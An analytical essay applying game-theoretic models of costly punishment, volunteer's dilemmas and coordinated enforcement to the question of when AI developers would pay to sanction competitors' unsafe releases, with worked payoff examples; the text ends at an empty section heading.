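# When AI Developers Will Pay to Punish Each Other's Unsafe Releases

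## Why punishing an unsafe release is itself a free-rider problem

AI developers compete to release more capable systems, and testing a system or building safeguards for it takes time and money that a competitor may choose not to spend. In an *unsafe release*, a developer makes a system available without the safeguards its risks call for, so that others bear part of the possible harm. Some of that harm falls on other developers. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a failure that damages public trust in the whole industry, and notes that American nuclear operators created and funded a private regulator after the Three Mile Island accident.

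Governments can penalise unsafe releases through regulation, and courts can do so through liability. Where both are weak or slow, developers could try to impose a loss, or *sanction*, on a competitor that released unsafely. A developer gives something up to impose a sanction, but every developer shares in any safety that results. Each therefore has a reason to wait for another to act. Researchers on cooperation call this the second-order free-rider problem, because it arises when developers try to solve a first one, the temptation to release unsafely.

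### The temptation to release

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described the first problem, a collective action problem among AI companies. They count a system as responsibly developed if most people would find its risks tolerable, given how severe the harm could be, and would accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. A company "cooperates" if it keeps investing acceptably in responsible development and "defects" if it does not. Cooperating companies still compete on research. The collective action problem arises when all companies would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it would do better by defecting.

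The mechanism is a race to the bottom. When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut theirs too. Askell and colleagues assume that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they concede that it may not. They argue that drug makers, who also value speed, avoid the same outcome because regulation, liability and market forces make firms in older industries bear more of the cost of their own failures.

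In an invented example with six developers, an unsafe release raises its maker's payoff by 6 and lowers the payoff of each of the other five by 4. Each developer is therefore 6 better off releasing, whatever the others do. But if all six release, each gains 6 from its own release and loses 20 from the others', for a net payoff of −14, compared with 0 if none had released.

Askell and colleagues write the choice as an inequality. A company that expects cooperation from the other side with probability *p* should cooperate if

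*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

where *a* is its payoff when both sides cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects alone and *d* when both defect. With the other five developers as the other side, *a* is 0, *b* is −20, *c* is 6 and *d* is −14. Defecting comes out 6 ahead at every value of *p*, so trust alone does not help. Something has to change the payoffs.

A sanction can deter an unsafe release by making it unprofitable. Suppose it reduces the sanctioner's payoff by 1 and the target's by 8. An unsafe release that would have gained the developer 6 now loses it 2, so one certain sanction is enough to deter it. An uncertain sanction deters only a developer that puts its probability above three-quarters, because only then does the expected loss exceed 6.

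### Sanctions and their price

Askell and colleagues suggest criticism, economic and legal penalties, and incentives specific to AI development, such as early access to new computing hardware. They do not say which developer would pay for these measures. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, name two measures a developer could take by itself: reporting misconduct to authorities or the media, and refusing to share and collaborate. A developer might also cut off a competitor's access to its models, or test the competitor's system and publish the results.

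Refusing to collaborate forfeits whatever the joint work would have produced. If several developers refuse together, they also run a legal risk. In Project Glasswing, for example, some 40 firms share technical data and have access to an advanced model. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, warned that this coalition could look like a concerted refusal to deal, which could be illegal in itself. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, reports that leading laboratories want to work together on safety but fear antitrust liability for doing so. A developer that refuses alone avoids the problem of concerted action but bears the whole loss itself.

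Cutting off access costs revenue, and a competitor may take the business. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought. Its stated reason was that it didn't trust the new owner to respect contracts, not safety, but the case gives some idea of how much such a step can hurt its target. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, Cursor's chief executive put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%, and users could still reach the models with their own keys or through cloud services. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor* reported that Anthropic said it would add computing power for its own models in Cursor.

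Going to the authorities or the press takes more work than it seems to, because the sanctioner needs evidence that others will believe. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) presents a simulation of developers and users in which bad coverage damages an unsafe developer's reputation. In the simulation, coverage could lead developers to make safe products, but not when the information was too unreliable, or when following the media or making products safe cost too much.

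Testing a competitor's system takes staff and computing power, and it may happen only after the system has done some harm. The International Center for Law & Economics, drawing on Felstead's analysis, notes that a 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only models that were already public.

The target can also retaliate, which *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* lists among the costs of punishing. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) cites earlier work in which cooperators grew less willing to punish once their targets could retaliate, and cooperation broke down. The cost of 1 in the example is therefore an assumption that favors punishment. Models commonly make similar assumptions. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), for instance,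 sets the fine above the cost of imposing it.

Exclusion may work differently from a fine. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) presents a model in which cooperators can exclude free-riders from a shared benefit. This can overcome the second-order free-rider problem even when exclusion is costly and sometimes fails. Developers could exclude a competitor from joint research, but they could hardly keep it from benefiting from the public trust that their own caution protects.

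### Why answering in kind is not a sanction

A developer could also respond to an unsafe release with an unsafe release of its own. In the example, the responder gains 6, so it would need no persuading. The original offender loses only 4, less than it gained from its own release, and each of the four bystanders also loses 4. If all five other developers respond this way, the offender loses 20, which might deter an offender that expected it, but all six developers end up at −14.

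*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* argues more generally that cooperators who withdraw stop the exploitation but lose the benefits of cooperating, whereas punishing the free-rider keeps those benefits. OpenAI's 2019 text describes how withdrawal can spiral when one party loses trust and stops cooperating, and then others stop too. Han and colleagues found that, in their model of an AI race, a developer that starts out safe and then copies its competitor's last move does not improve safety, so they turned to targeted sanctions.

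### Why each developer leaves the sanction to others

Suppose one of the six developers has released unsafely, and the other five have each lost 4. A developer that imposes a sanction ends at −5, while one that doesn't stays at −4, whatever the others do. If the sanction comes too late to undo the harm and doesn't change anyone's later conduct, each of the five does best by leaving it to the others, so nobody imposes one. The offender can predict this before releasing, so the threat doesn't deter it, even though everyone agrees that a sanction would outweigh the offender's gain.

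A developer that releases unsafely while others bear the cost of safety is a *first-order free-rider*. One that releases safely but leaves the sanctioning to others is a *second-order free-rider*. An *enforcer* (a "punisher" in the models) releases safely and also sanctions developers that release unsafely.

The free-rider problem depends heavily on the assumption about later conduct. *When Punishment Pays* argues that in repeated games among the same players, punishment is often in the punisher's own interest, in which case it poses no second-order dilemma. A developer that spent 1 on a sanction would save 4 if the sanction prevented a single later release.

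Some violations will occur even when deterrence works because, as Askell and colleagues point out, a company may fail to foresee the consequences of investing too little in safety and so defect unintentionally. If each developer releases unsafely by mistake in 10% of periods, an enforcer that sanctions every case expects 0.5 violations per period among the other five developers, and loses 0.5 by sanctioning them. A second-order free-rider avoids this loss. Both suffer the same harm from others' mistakes and the same sanctions for their own, so their expected payoffs differ only by that 0.5. If mistakes fall to 1% of periods, the difference falls to 0.05.

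Henrich and Boyd (2001) showed in *Why People Punish Defectors* that, in general, this gap is roughly the group size times the error rate times the cost of punishing. The gap therefore shrinks as unsafe releases become rarer, whereas a safe developer still forgoes 6 every period if there are no sanctions. A fairly weak force might therefore sustain enforcement even if it were too weak to sustain safety directly.

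Henrich and Boyd propose that conformity, the habit of copying whatever most others do, can sustain punishment. They measure its strength from 0, where people copy only the successful, to 1, where they copy only the majority. Conformity must exceed 0.5 to sustain cooperation without punishment. To sustain punishment, it need only exceed about the error rate multiplied by the ratio of the cost of punishing to the loss inflicted. In the example, that is 0.1 × 1/8, or 0.0125. The evidence they cite for conformity comes from individuals in perceptual tasks, votes and cooperative dilemmas, and company boards may not behave similarly. Henrich and Boyd also don't think it is enough to add punishment for those who fail to punish, since somebody then has to bear the cost of that too.

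### Which arrangements can last

The table gives one developer's payoff for each course of action. It leaves out mistakes and assumes that every enforcer sanctions every unsafe release, so the sanctions add up.

| Enforcers among the other five (the rest release unsafely) | Release unsafely | Release safely and sanction | Release safely, leave sanctioning to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14 | −25 | −20 |
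| 1 | −18 | −20 | −16 |
| 2 | −22 | −15 | −12 |
| 3 | −26 | −10 | −8 |
| 4 | −30 | −5 | −4 |
| 5 | −34 | 0 | 0 |

An *equilibrium* is a state in which no developer can gain by changing its own conduct while the others keep to theirs. Six unsafe developers are in equilibrium because, in the top row, −14 is better than both alternatives. Six enforcers are in equilibrium only if nobody ever makes a mistake. At a 10% mistake rate, any one of them gains 0.5 by giving up enforcement.

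A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if a rare alternative cannot displace it once it is common. Unsafe release is stable here. Enforcement is stable against a lone unsafe developer, which would lose 34, but not against a lone second-order free-rider. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* describes how second-order free-riding then eliminates the punishers, after which first-order free-riding eliminates the cooperators.

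In a *stable mix*, enforcers and free-riders coexist, and the population returns to that state after a small disturbance. This requires enforcers to earn more than free-riders when enforcers are scarce and less when they are plentiful. The table shows no such mix of enforcers and second-order free-riders, because the enforcer never earns more in any row. This could change if the last remaining enforcer expected five unsafe releases to follow if it withdrew, because it would then be weighing 0.5 a period against a loss of 20.

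*Risk dominance* compares two strategies that can each resist being replaced by the other. The risk-dominant strategy earns more against an even mixture of both, and in large populations it is more likely to take over. Against such a mixture, an enforcer averages −12.5 and an unsafe developer averages −24, so enforcement is risk-dominant over unsafe release. In this example, enforcers can cope with unsafe competitors once there are a few enforcers, but they have more trouble with safe developers that leave the punishing to them.

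### What evolution means for six firms

Strategies in these models can spread by imitation instead of genetic inheritance. In the version that Han and colleagues use, a player compares its payoff with another player's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random. For firms, imitation would mean adopting the release practices of a competitor that is doing well. Entry and exit can have a similar effect if firms that fall behind close and new ones imitate the survivors.

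This reading fits six developers poorly. One firm's change of policy shifts a sixth of the population, so a single board decision can matter more than any average tendency, and results for large populations give only loose guidance. New entrants at the frontier need a great deal of capital and may not appear in time to replace anyone. The firms also differ in size and in what they can do to each other, while players in the simpler models are interchangeable. The common assumption of a *well-mixed population*, in which anyone may meet anyone, does fit reasonably well, because six developers in one market all affect one another.

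The prediction changes if firms calculate their own payoffs instead of copying successful competitors. With one enforcer among five unsafe developers, the enforcer earns −25 and each of the others earns −18. A developer that copies success will stay unsafe, because the only safe firm it can observe is doing worst. But the sanction deters a developer that works out its own options, because releasing safely would raise its payoff from −18 to −16.

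Copying also takes time. Askell and colleagues warn that if AI progress is rapid enough, responsible development may be more like a game played once than a repeated one. Developers would then have fewer rounds to learn from one another's results or build a record of punishing.

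## Models in which punishing repays the punisher

A developer can gain by imposing a sanction if the sanction prevents later unsafe releases. In the example, imposing a sanction lowers the developer's payoff by 1 and each release prevented saves it 4, so a developer that cares only about its own payoff should impose the sanction if it sees a better than one-in-four chance of preventing a later release. Every developer would still prefer that another developer impose the sanction, but if no other developer will, it does better at those odds by imposing the sanction itself than by doing nothing.

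Roberts, in *When Punishment Pays*, turned this reasoning into a formula. Punishing costs the punisher *p* and the target *q*. Cooperating costs the cooperator *c*, after subtracting whatever it gains from its own act, and gives each other member of the group *b*. Roberts assumes that a punished free-rider cooperates until it has spent as much on cooperating as it lost through punishment, which takes *q*/*c* acts of cooperation. Each of those acts gives the punisher *b*, so punishing pays when

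*p* < *qb*/*c*.

In the example, *q* is 8, *b* is 4 and *c* is 6, the amount a developer forgoes by releasing safely. The right-hand side is about 5.3, compared with a cost of 1.

### How enforcers and free-riders come to coexist

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, modeled punishment that makes free-riders cooperate. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow and colleagues) reports that in their model, cooperation and punishment both died out when each helped the group but left the individual worse off. But when punishers gained more in the long run from the extra cooperation than they lost by punishing, enforcers, second-order free-riders and first-order free-riders could all persist together.

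A ten-period version of the example shows why. The payoffs are the same, but a first-order free-rider now releases safely once someone has sanctioned it. The table shows one developer's total payoff over the ten periods, depending on what the other five do.

| The other five developers | First-order free-rider | Enforcer | Second-order free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 first-order free-riders | −140 | −25 | −200 |
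| 4 enforcers, 1 first-order free-rider | −30 | −5 | −4 |
| 5 second-order free-riders | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 second-order free-riders, 2 first-order free-riders | −20 | −10 | −80 |

Suppose everyone starts out releasing unsafely. A lone enforcer has a bad first period and nine quiet ones and ends at −25, while a developer that also releases unsafely ends at −140. Enforcement therefore spreads. Once most developers enforce, a developer does slightly better by leaving the sanctions to them, so these second-order free-riders multiply. When only they remain, nobody punishes an unsafe release, and a developer can gain 60 by releasing unsafely. As more developers do so, enforcing becomes the best choice again.

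Each strategy can therefore recover when it becomes scarce, which pulls the population back toward a mix after a disturbance. The table alone doesn't prove that the shares settle, because the same pull could keep them circling forever. Boyd and Richerson found an equilibrium in which all three strategies remain.

These models have a large population whose members meet in many small groups. Unlike in models of group selection, the groups don't compete with one another, but members can compare payoffs across them. In the first row, the enforcer ends at −25, which is worse than the −18 of the five developers it reformed but better than the −140 of developers in groups where nobody enforced. Six frontier developers make up a single group and have no other groups to learn from, so enforcement can last only if they calculate their own payoffs instead of copying whichever competitor is doing best.

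Roberts simulated a similar process in groups of three, starting from a population with no cooperators and no punishers. Cooperation stayed at about 1% when free-riders ignored punishment, but cooperative strategies rose to about 94% of the population when free-riders responded to it. In the second case, about 48% of agents cooperated and punished, 46% cooperated without punishing, and the remaining 6% cooperated only when punished. Cooperative strategies reached 12% when groups met an average of once, but four meetings were enough to reach about 94% again.

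Henrich and Boyd are less optimistic about the number of enforcers, describing Boyd and Richerson's result as showing that punishment with a net benefit to the punisher can spread at first but cannot become more than modestly common. Group size helps explain the difference. An enforcer that must punish every free-rider has more of them to punish in a larger group, and a second enforcer adds nothing if the first has already changed the free-riders' conduct. Roberts's formula also becomes harder to satisfy as the group grows. If a punisher gives up 1 unit to take 3 from its target, each unit contributed must produce more than 0.75 units in total for a group of three, but more than 5 for a group of twenty.

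### Punishing those who fail to punish

Boyd and Richerson also considered enforcers that punish cooperators for failing to punish. They found that this strategy, once common, can stabilize almost any behavior.

Suppose all six developers follow one rule: release safely, and sanction anyone who breaks any part of this rule. A developer that skips a sanction saves 1 now and loses 8 later, even if only one other developer sanctions it. Imposing that second sanction also lowers the punisher's own payoff, which was Henrich and Boyd's objection to this kind of solution. But a developer that fails to sanction the shirker also breaks the rule and faces the same loss of 8. Because the rule applies to its own enforcement, it needs no separate punishment for each further level of shirking.

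The same arithmetic applies to rules that have nothing to do with safety. A rule could require every developer to match a competitor's release within a month, tested or not. Compliance might cost 5 and help nobody, but each developer would comply to avoid losing 8. *Evolutionary Stability in the Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma* gives the example of a company that sanctions another for breaking a cartel's agreed price. Firms can evidently also use punishment to protect an arrangement that harms their customers.

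The result therefore explains how a rule lasts, but not why developers would settle on a safe one or how that rule would get started. A single developer that followed it among five unsafe competitors would have to impose ten sanctions in each period, punishing each competitor once for its own release and once for tolerating the others'. Researchers have often used competition between groups to explain why cooperative rules win out.

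Developers would also need to know who had punished an unsafe release, not only whether the release was safe. They could easily see a published test or an open refusal to supply, but not a confidential report to a regulator, and they might mistake a quiet refusal to collaborate for an ordinary business decision. If they did not notice a sanction, the developer that imposed it would appear to have shirked.

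Suppose others notice a sanction with probability *s*. An enforcer pays 1 and expects to lose a further 8(1 − *s*), while a shirker loses 8, so enforcing costs less whenever *s* exceeds one-eighth. But if others notice only half of all sanctions, a faithful enforcer expects to lose 5 per offense it punishes, and its competitors waste money sanctioning it. Krasnow and colleagues also doubt that people punish cooperators for failing to punish.

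### When one sanction is enough

A sanction can also benefit the punisher immediately if it makes the offender withdraw the system. A published test that anyone can repeat might do this, and a second developer that published the same test would add nothing. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. One volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for everyone, but each player would rather someone else volunteered, and if nobody does, everyone goes without. Raihani and Bshary (2011) applied the idea to punishment in *The Evolution of Punishment in n-Player Public Goods Games*.

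Suppose withdrawal is worth *v* to each of *N* observers, a sanction costs *k*, and *k* is less than *v*. Let *a* be the probability that any one observer abstains. An observer that sanctions gets *v* − *k* for certain. One that abstains gets *v* unless all the others abstain too, which happens with probability *a*^(*N* − 1). Its expected payoff is therefore *v*(1 − *a*^(*N* − 1)). The two choices are equally good when

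*a* = (*k*/*v*)^(1/(*N* − 1)).

In the example, *k* is 1, and *v* is 4 if withdrawal prevents all the harm. With five observers, each abstains from sanctioning with probability 0.71, so all five abstain in 18% of cases. The chance that everyone abstains is 6% with two observers and 23% with twenty, and it never exceeds *k*/*v*, or 25%, however many observers there are.

Adding observers makes each of them much less likely to act, but it makes inaction by the whole group only somewhat more likely. With five observers in the example, someone acts 82% of the time, which is above the 75% needed for a single sanction to deter an unsafe release. But the arrangement is wasteful, because in 46% of cases two or more developers impose sanctions when one would have been enough.

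This mix is stable because sanctioning is worth less to each observer when the others do it more often. If each observer sanctioned only 20% of the time, the other four would all abstain in 41% of cases. Sanctioning would then bring an expected benefit of 1.64 for a cost of 1, so more observers would do it. If each sanctioned 40% of the time, the other four would all abstain in only 13% of cases, the expected benefit would fall to 0.52, and some observers would stop.

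The same reasoning applies if each developer has a fixed policy and developers meet at random in a large population. Enforcers would then make up 29% of the population, and second-order free-riders 71%. Roberts derived the equivalent formula for two observers, with *qb*/*c* in place of *v*. Using values from an earlier experiment, he estimated that about two-thirds of players would punish.

*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) points out that someone is more likely to provide a public good when failing to provide it would do more damage. If withdrawal were worth 8 to each of the five observers, all five would abstain in about 7% of cases, compared with 60% if it were worth only 1.5. Developers might therefore respond to a dramatic failure but tolerate a series of smaller ones that do more harm in total.

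For the same reason, nobody will impose a sanction after the harm is done if withdrawal, which is then worth little, is worth less than the sanction costs. The derivation also assumes that one sanction is enough to force withdrawal. If it takes several developers acting together, a single sanction achieves nothing, and the developers face a coordination problem.

### When one developer has more to gain

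Real developers differ in how much they would lose by punishing a competitor and how much they would lose from its unsafe release. A company that supplies the offender with computing power can hurt it at less expense than one that can only criticize it. A company that sells mainly on its reputation for safety may lose more when the public stops trusting AI.

*Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) shows that such differences change the outcome. There is still an equilibrium in which everyone acts with some probability, but the player with the most to gain acts least often. Suppose withdrawal is worth 5 to one developer and 4 to each of the other four observers. The first would sanction 16% of the time and each of the others 33%. The others have to act more often because the first developer would otherwise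 always prefer to act.

That equilibrium isn't evolutionarily stable. If the others come to expect the developer with the larger stake to sanction slightly more often, each has a reason to sanction less. That gives the developer with the larger stake more reason to sanction, and the process continues until it always sanctions and the others never do. This outcome is stable however many other developers there are.

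Equal developers could also settle on a single enforcer. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* notes that there is one such equilibrium for each player, with that player as the sole punisher, but that players can't easily reach one without communicating. If everyone waits for someone else to punish, the whole group may lose. AI developers that agreed in advance on who would punish might face the antitrust problem of concerted action. A visible difference between them could determine who punishes without an agreement.

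Przepiorka and Diekmann tested this with 252 students in Zurich. In each round, one player could steal 50 units from each of the others, and any victim could pay to recover everybody's money. When there were two victims who faced the same cost of 25 units, each punished the thief 47% of the time, close to the predicted 50%. When there were five, each did so 24% of the time, compared with a predicted 16%. Because victims in the larger groups held back less than predicted, the chance that at least one of them acted did not fall significantly.

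In other groups, sanctioning cost one victim 25 and the rest 35. The low-cost victim did most of the sanctioning from the start, and in the last five of the fifteen rounds that player sanctioned 90% of the time when there was one other victim and 84% when there were four. The researchers looked at this trend over time only after seeing the data, and they say it needs confirmation. Players changed roles and groups every round, so no one had to be the enforcer permanently.

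A developer that punishes unsafe releases year after year might resent paying for its competitors' safety. Myatt and Wallace's *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma* models players who usually choose the better response but sometimes don't. In their model, the long-run volunteer need not have the lowest cost, because a steadier player with a higher cost may take over the role. Similarly, a developer with a consistent policy could end up as the enforcer even if a competitor could punish more cheaply. If the enforcer itself releases unsafely, the other developers have no habit of punishing.

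### Punishing only some of the time

An enforcer in Boyd and Richerson's model punishes every free-rider every time. Krasnow and colleagues dropped this requirement in a computer simulation. Each agent had one probability of cooperating unprompted and another of punishing any given free-rider, and the two could evolve separately, so an agent could cooperate and leave all the punishing to others.

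Agents played in groups of 5 to 25. An agent that cooperated gave up 1 unit of payoff and gave every member of the group, including itself, a benefit *b* between 0.2 and 1. Cooperating therefore left it 1 − *b* worse off in a group of any size. Each agent could then give up 1 unit to punish a free-rider, which lost 0.9. Agents remembered who had punished them and cooperated whenever one of those agents was in their group. They could not learn from seeing others punished, so no agent gained a wider reputation for punishing. At the end of each generation, agents with higher payoffs left more offspring, with small random changes to the two probabilities. Each run lasted 10,000 generations.

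In many models, punishers gain a relative advantage simply because their targets lose more than they do. The researchers removed this advantage by making the punisher lose more than its target each time, so punishment could spread only through its effect on later conduct.

In repeat runs with agents that had no memory of being punished, the willingness to punish almost always evolved to zero. The exception was *b* = 1, where cooperating did not lower an agent's own payoff and so needed no enforcement. In one run with memory, with groups of five and *b* = 0.8, agents evolved to punish about 20% of free-riding and to cooperate unprompted about 90% of the time. In the matching run without memory, unprompted cooperation stayed at 2–3%.

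When each agent had a 20% chance of punishing a free-rider, a free-rider in a group with four others had a 59% chance of being punished by at least one of them. In groups of 20 with the same benefit, agents punished only about 10% of free-riding, yet cooperation stayed at 90% or more. By then, almost every free-rider had met someone who had punished it before, and each agent had done only a small part of the punishing.

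The parameters also favored punishment. In the run with groups of five, two agents could expect to meet about 50 more times, so an agent that spent 1 to convert a free-rider could gain up to 40. Agents evolved to punish less when they expected fewer meetings or when cooperation produced smaller benefits.

Krasnow and colleagues also compared fixed groups with groups reshuffled every round, keeping the expected number of meetings between any two agents about the same. More punishment evolved in the reshuffled groups. In a fixed group, punishing has most of its effect in the first round, after which the free-riders have changed their behavior. In reshuffled groups, agents keep meeting free-riders they haven't yet punished. AI developers are closer to a fixed group, although new companies or new leaders may never have faced a sanction.

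Within each simulated population, agents that were more willing to cooperate were no more willing to punish. Most agents punished occasionally and otherwise left it to others, so the population did not divide into enforcers and free-riders. Battu (2021) also found that punishment could evolve without a spatial structure, in *Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators*. But Battu assumed that the agents most willing to contribute were also the most willing to punish. That assumption allows for few second-order free-riders, so the result provides little evidence about how to overcome them.

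Occasional enforcement could be enough in the example too. If each of the other five developers independently sanctions an unsafe release with probability *r*, the offender expects to lose 40*r*, so the release stops being profitable once *r* exceeds 0.15. But each developer's sanctions would have to be unpredictable enough that the offender couldn't pick a safe moment to release.

### If the target does not reform

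Krasnow and Delton's *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* (2016) lists three conditions behind the simulation's result: punishment makes free-riders cooperate, agents live long enough to benefit from this, and agents punish only some of the time. AI developers could easily meet the last condition, but the other two are less certain. The simulated agents always cooperated in the presence of a past punisher, and Krasnow and colleagues set the loss from punishment above the net loss from cooperating. An early release may be worth far more to a company than its competitors can take away. If the gain in the example were 10 instead of 6, a single sanction of 8 would not deter the offender, and an enforcer acting alone would lose 1 each period and gain nothing.

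Some experiments also cast doubt on whether punished players reform. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), strong and weak players played each other in a repeated two-player game. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishment brought no additional benefit, and in some circumstances it made the target more likely to keep defecting and to retaliate. Roberts argues that pairs are a poor test, because a player can already respond to a single partner by withholding cooperation without harming bystanders. A group of six developers does include bystanders, but that doesn't show that a punished company would reform.

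Punishers may not be trying to reform anyone. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, studied 2,010 people in the United Kingdom and the United States and found that the most common strategy was never to punish. This is compatible with a stable mix of punishers and non-punishers, since most players in a volunteer's dilemma may abstain. But they also point out that people could punish to even out payoffs or to improve their own relative position. The second motive is hard to rule out for competing companies. A sanction that takes customers from a competitor might pay for itself even if the competitor doesn't change its behavior, and it would pay just as well against a competitor that had released safely.

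Roberts excluded this possibility by allowing agents to punish only free-riders, as did Krasnow and colleagues. *Punishment*, a survey of the experimental evidence, reports that people usually punish defectors, but that in some societies cooperators are equally or almost equally likely to be punished. Roberts observes that punishing cooperators cannot encourage cooperation, since they then bear the costs of both cooperating and being punished. A developer that expected to be punished whatever it released would have no reason to forgo the 6.

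Retaliation can remove the enforcer's profit even when the target reforms. If an offender answers a sanction with an equally damaging one, the enforcer loses 9 in total and must prevent at least three later releases, instead of one, to come out ahead. In the volunteer's dilemma, a loss of 9 is more than the 4 that withdrawal is worth, so nobody acts.

Roberts included retaliation in what a punisher loses by punishing, so that punisher and target lose the same amount. In his groups of three, about 81% of agents still had a cooperative strategy if the group doubled members' contributions, but only 1% did if it multiplied them by 1.5. Wolff, in *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, instead let retaliation evolve along with the other strategies. When agents occasionally changed strategy at random, punishment could increase cooperation but could not stabilize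 full cooperation. Punishers could also lead the population to a partly cooperative mix in which no punishers remained.

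## Models with coordinated punishment, shared enforcement and the option to stay out

An offender can retaliate against one enforcer more easily than against several acting together. In the example, a lone enforcer that suffers retaliation loses 9 to secure a withdrawal worth 4 to it. If a second enforcer joined and the total loss fell by half, each would lose 2.25, which is less than the withdrawal is worth to it.

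*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models enforcers who first find out how many others are willing to punish, and hold back if there are too few. The paper cites ethnographic evidence that people in small societies arrange punishment through gossip, and don't punish unless most of the group thinks it legitimate.

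### How coordinated punishment works

Members of a large population meet in random groups of *n*, which last *T* periods on average. The first period has three stages.

In the signalling stage, each member can pay *q* to show that it is willing to punish. In the cooperation stage, each can pay *c* to give every member, including itself, *b*/*n*. Cooperating benefits the group, because *b* is greater than *c*, but it leaves the cooperator worse off, because *c* is greater than *b*/*n*. In the punishment stage, the enforcers together impose a loss *p* on each member that did not cooperate. If *m* enforcers take part, each expects to pay

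*k*/*m*^*a*.

If *a* is 1, returns are constant and the enforcers split a total cost of *k*, however many there are. If *a* is greater than 1, the total cost falls as more of them join. Boyd and colleagues set *a* to 2, so two enforcers each bear a quarter of the cost one would bear alone, and four each bear a sixteenth. They chose this value because a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt anyone. This reasoning fits the cost of retaliation better than the cost of lost revenue, since a developer that stops supplying an offender loses the same sales whether or not its competitors do the same.

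Each enforcer cooperates and punishes only if at least a threshold number, τ, of others have signalled, so cooperation and punishment start only with at least τ + 1 enforcers. If there are fewer, they all defect and lose only the cost of signalling. Non-enforcers do not signal, and they defect until someone punishes them. Later periods have no signalling stage. Enforcers keep punishing if at least τ others punished the last defection, and everyone cooperates except for occasional lapses.

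### Why enforcers gain only in groups with exactly enough of them

Enforcers can earn more than non-enforcers only in groups with exactly τ + 1 enforcers, where punishment and cooperation would both end if one of them stopped enforcing. In a group with fewer enforcers, each loses some payoff by sending a signal that has no effect. In a group with more, any one of them could stop punishing and still benefit from the same cooperation.

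In the benchmark case, groups have 18 members and last 25 periods on average, and cooperating produces twice what it costs. Members lapse 10% of the time, and *q*, *k* and *p* are each 1.5*c*. If punishment can start with two enforcers, they have to punish 16 defectors in the first period, and each ends up more than 5*c* worse off than if nobody had enforced. With three enforcers, each gains about 6*c*, and with four, more than 10*c*.

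The gain in these groups also has to make up for the losses in all the others. In the benchmark case with unrelated members, Boyd and colleagues found no stable mix of enforcers and non-enforcers at thresholds below 3, which means fewer than four enforcers. The gain of 6*c* is too small, however common enforcers are in the population. At a threshold of 3 or more, the two types can coexist.

When enforcers are rare, most of them are in groups with too few to meet the threshold. As they become more common, more groups have exactly enough, until enforcers earn as much as non-enforcers. This point is unstable, because enforcers die out below it and spread above it. If they spread far enough, many groups have more enforcers than they need, and earnings become equal again at a second, stable point. With a threshold of 3 and the benchmark values, enforcers make up roughly a tenth of the population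 at the unstable point and somewhat over a fifth at the stable one. A higher threshold raises both shares, so the stable mix contains more enforcers but is harder to reach.

In the stable mix, an enforcer would earn the same on average if it changed its strategy, but the population as a whole earns more than one without enforcers. With a threshold of 3, groups get about two-thirds of the gains available at higher thresholds.

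With constant returns, four enforcers would each lose 0.375*c* per offence instead of about 0.094*c*, and their strategy would be stable only if enforcers were much more common. In the developers' example, two enforcers facing retaliation would each lose 4.5, more than the 4 they stand to gain.

The mix of enforcers and non-enforcers survives second-order free-riders. The researchers added a type that cooperates from the start if it sees enough signals but never punishes. It displaced the original non-enforcers because it avoided the first round of punishment, but the share of enforcers stayed about the same. Enforcers keep their advantage where they are pivotal, because a group one enforcer short still loses all its cooperation. The model also allows for liars, which signal but don't punish. Signalling has to lower the signaller's payoff enough to make lying unprofitable.

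### How enforcers could spread from rarity

A population without enforcers is also stable in this model, unless cooperation is so valuable that a single enforcer can profit by punishing everyone else in its group. Outside that case, the model does not explain how enforcement would begin.

Boyd and colleagues therefore let similar individuals meet slightly more often than they would by chance. They set relatedness at 0.07, a rough estimate for groups of hunter-gatherers. Even a very rare enforcer can then expect about 1.2 others like it among its 17 companions. When cooperating produced four times what the cooperator gave up, enforcers with thresholds of 1 to 3 could spread from rarity. When it produced only twice what the cooperator gave up, enforcers could not spread at any threshold. Enforcers could also spread in groups of 72 and at lower relatedness, provided that cooperation was somewhat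 more valuable. Enforcers with higher thresholds could not displace those with lower ones, so enforcement did not become steadily more widespread.

Six developers can't rely on assortment, because it works by changing which of many groups an enforcer joins, and they have only one group. But they don't have to wait for willing enforcers to meet by chance. If three enforcers would be enough, the boards of three developers could change their policies in the same month.

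### Pivotal firms and credible signals

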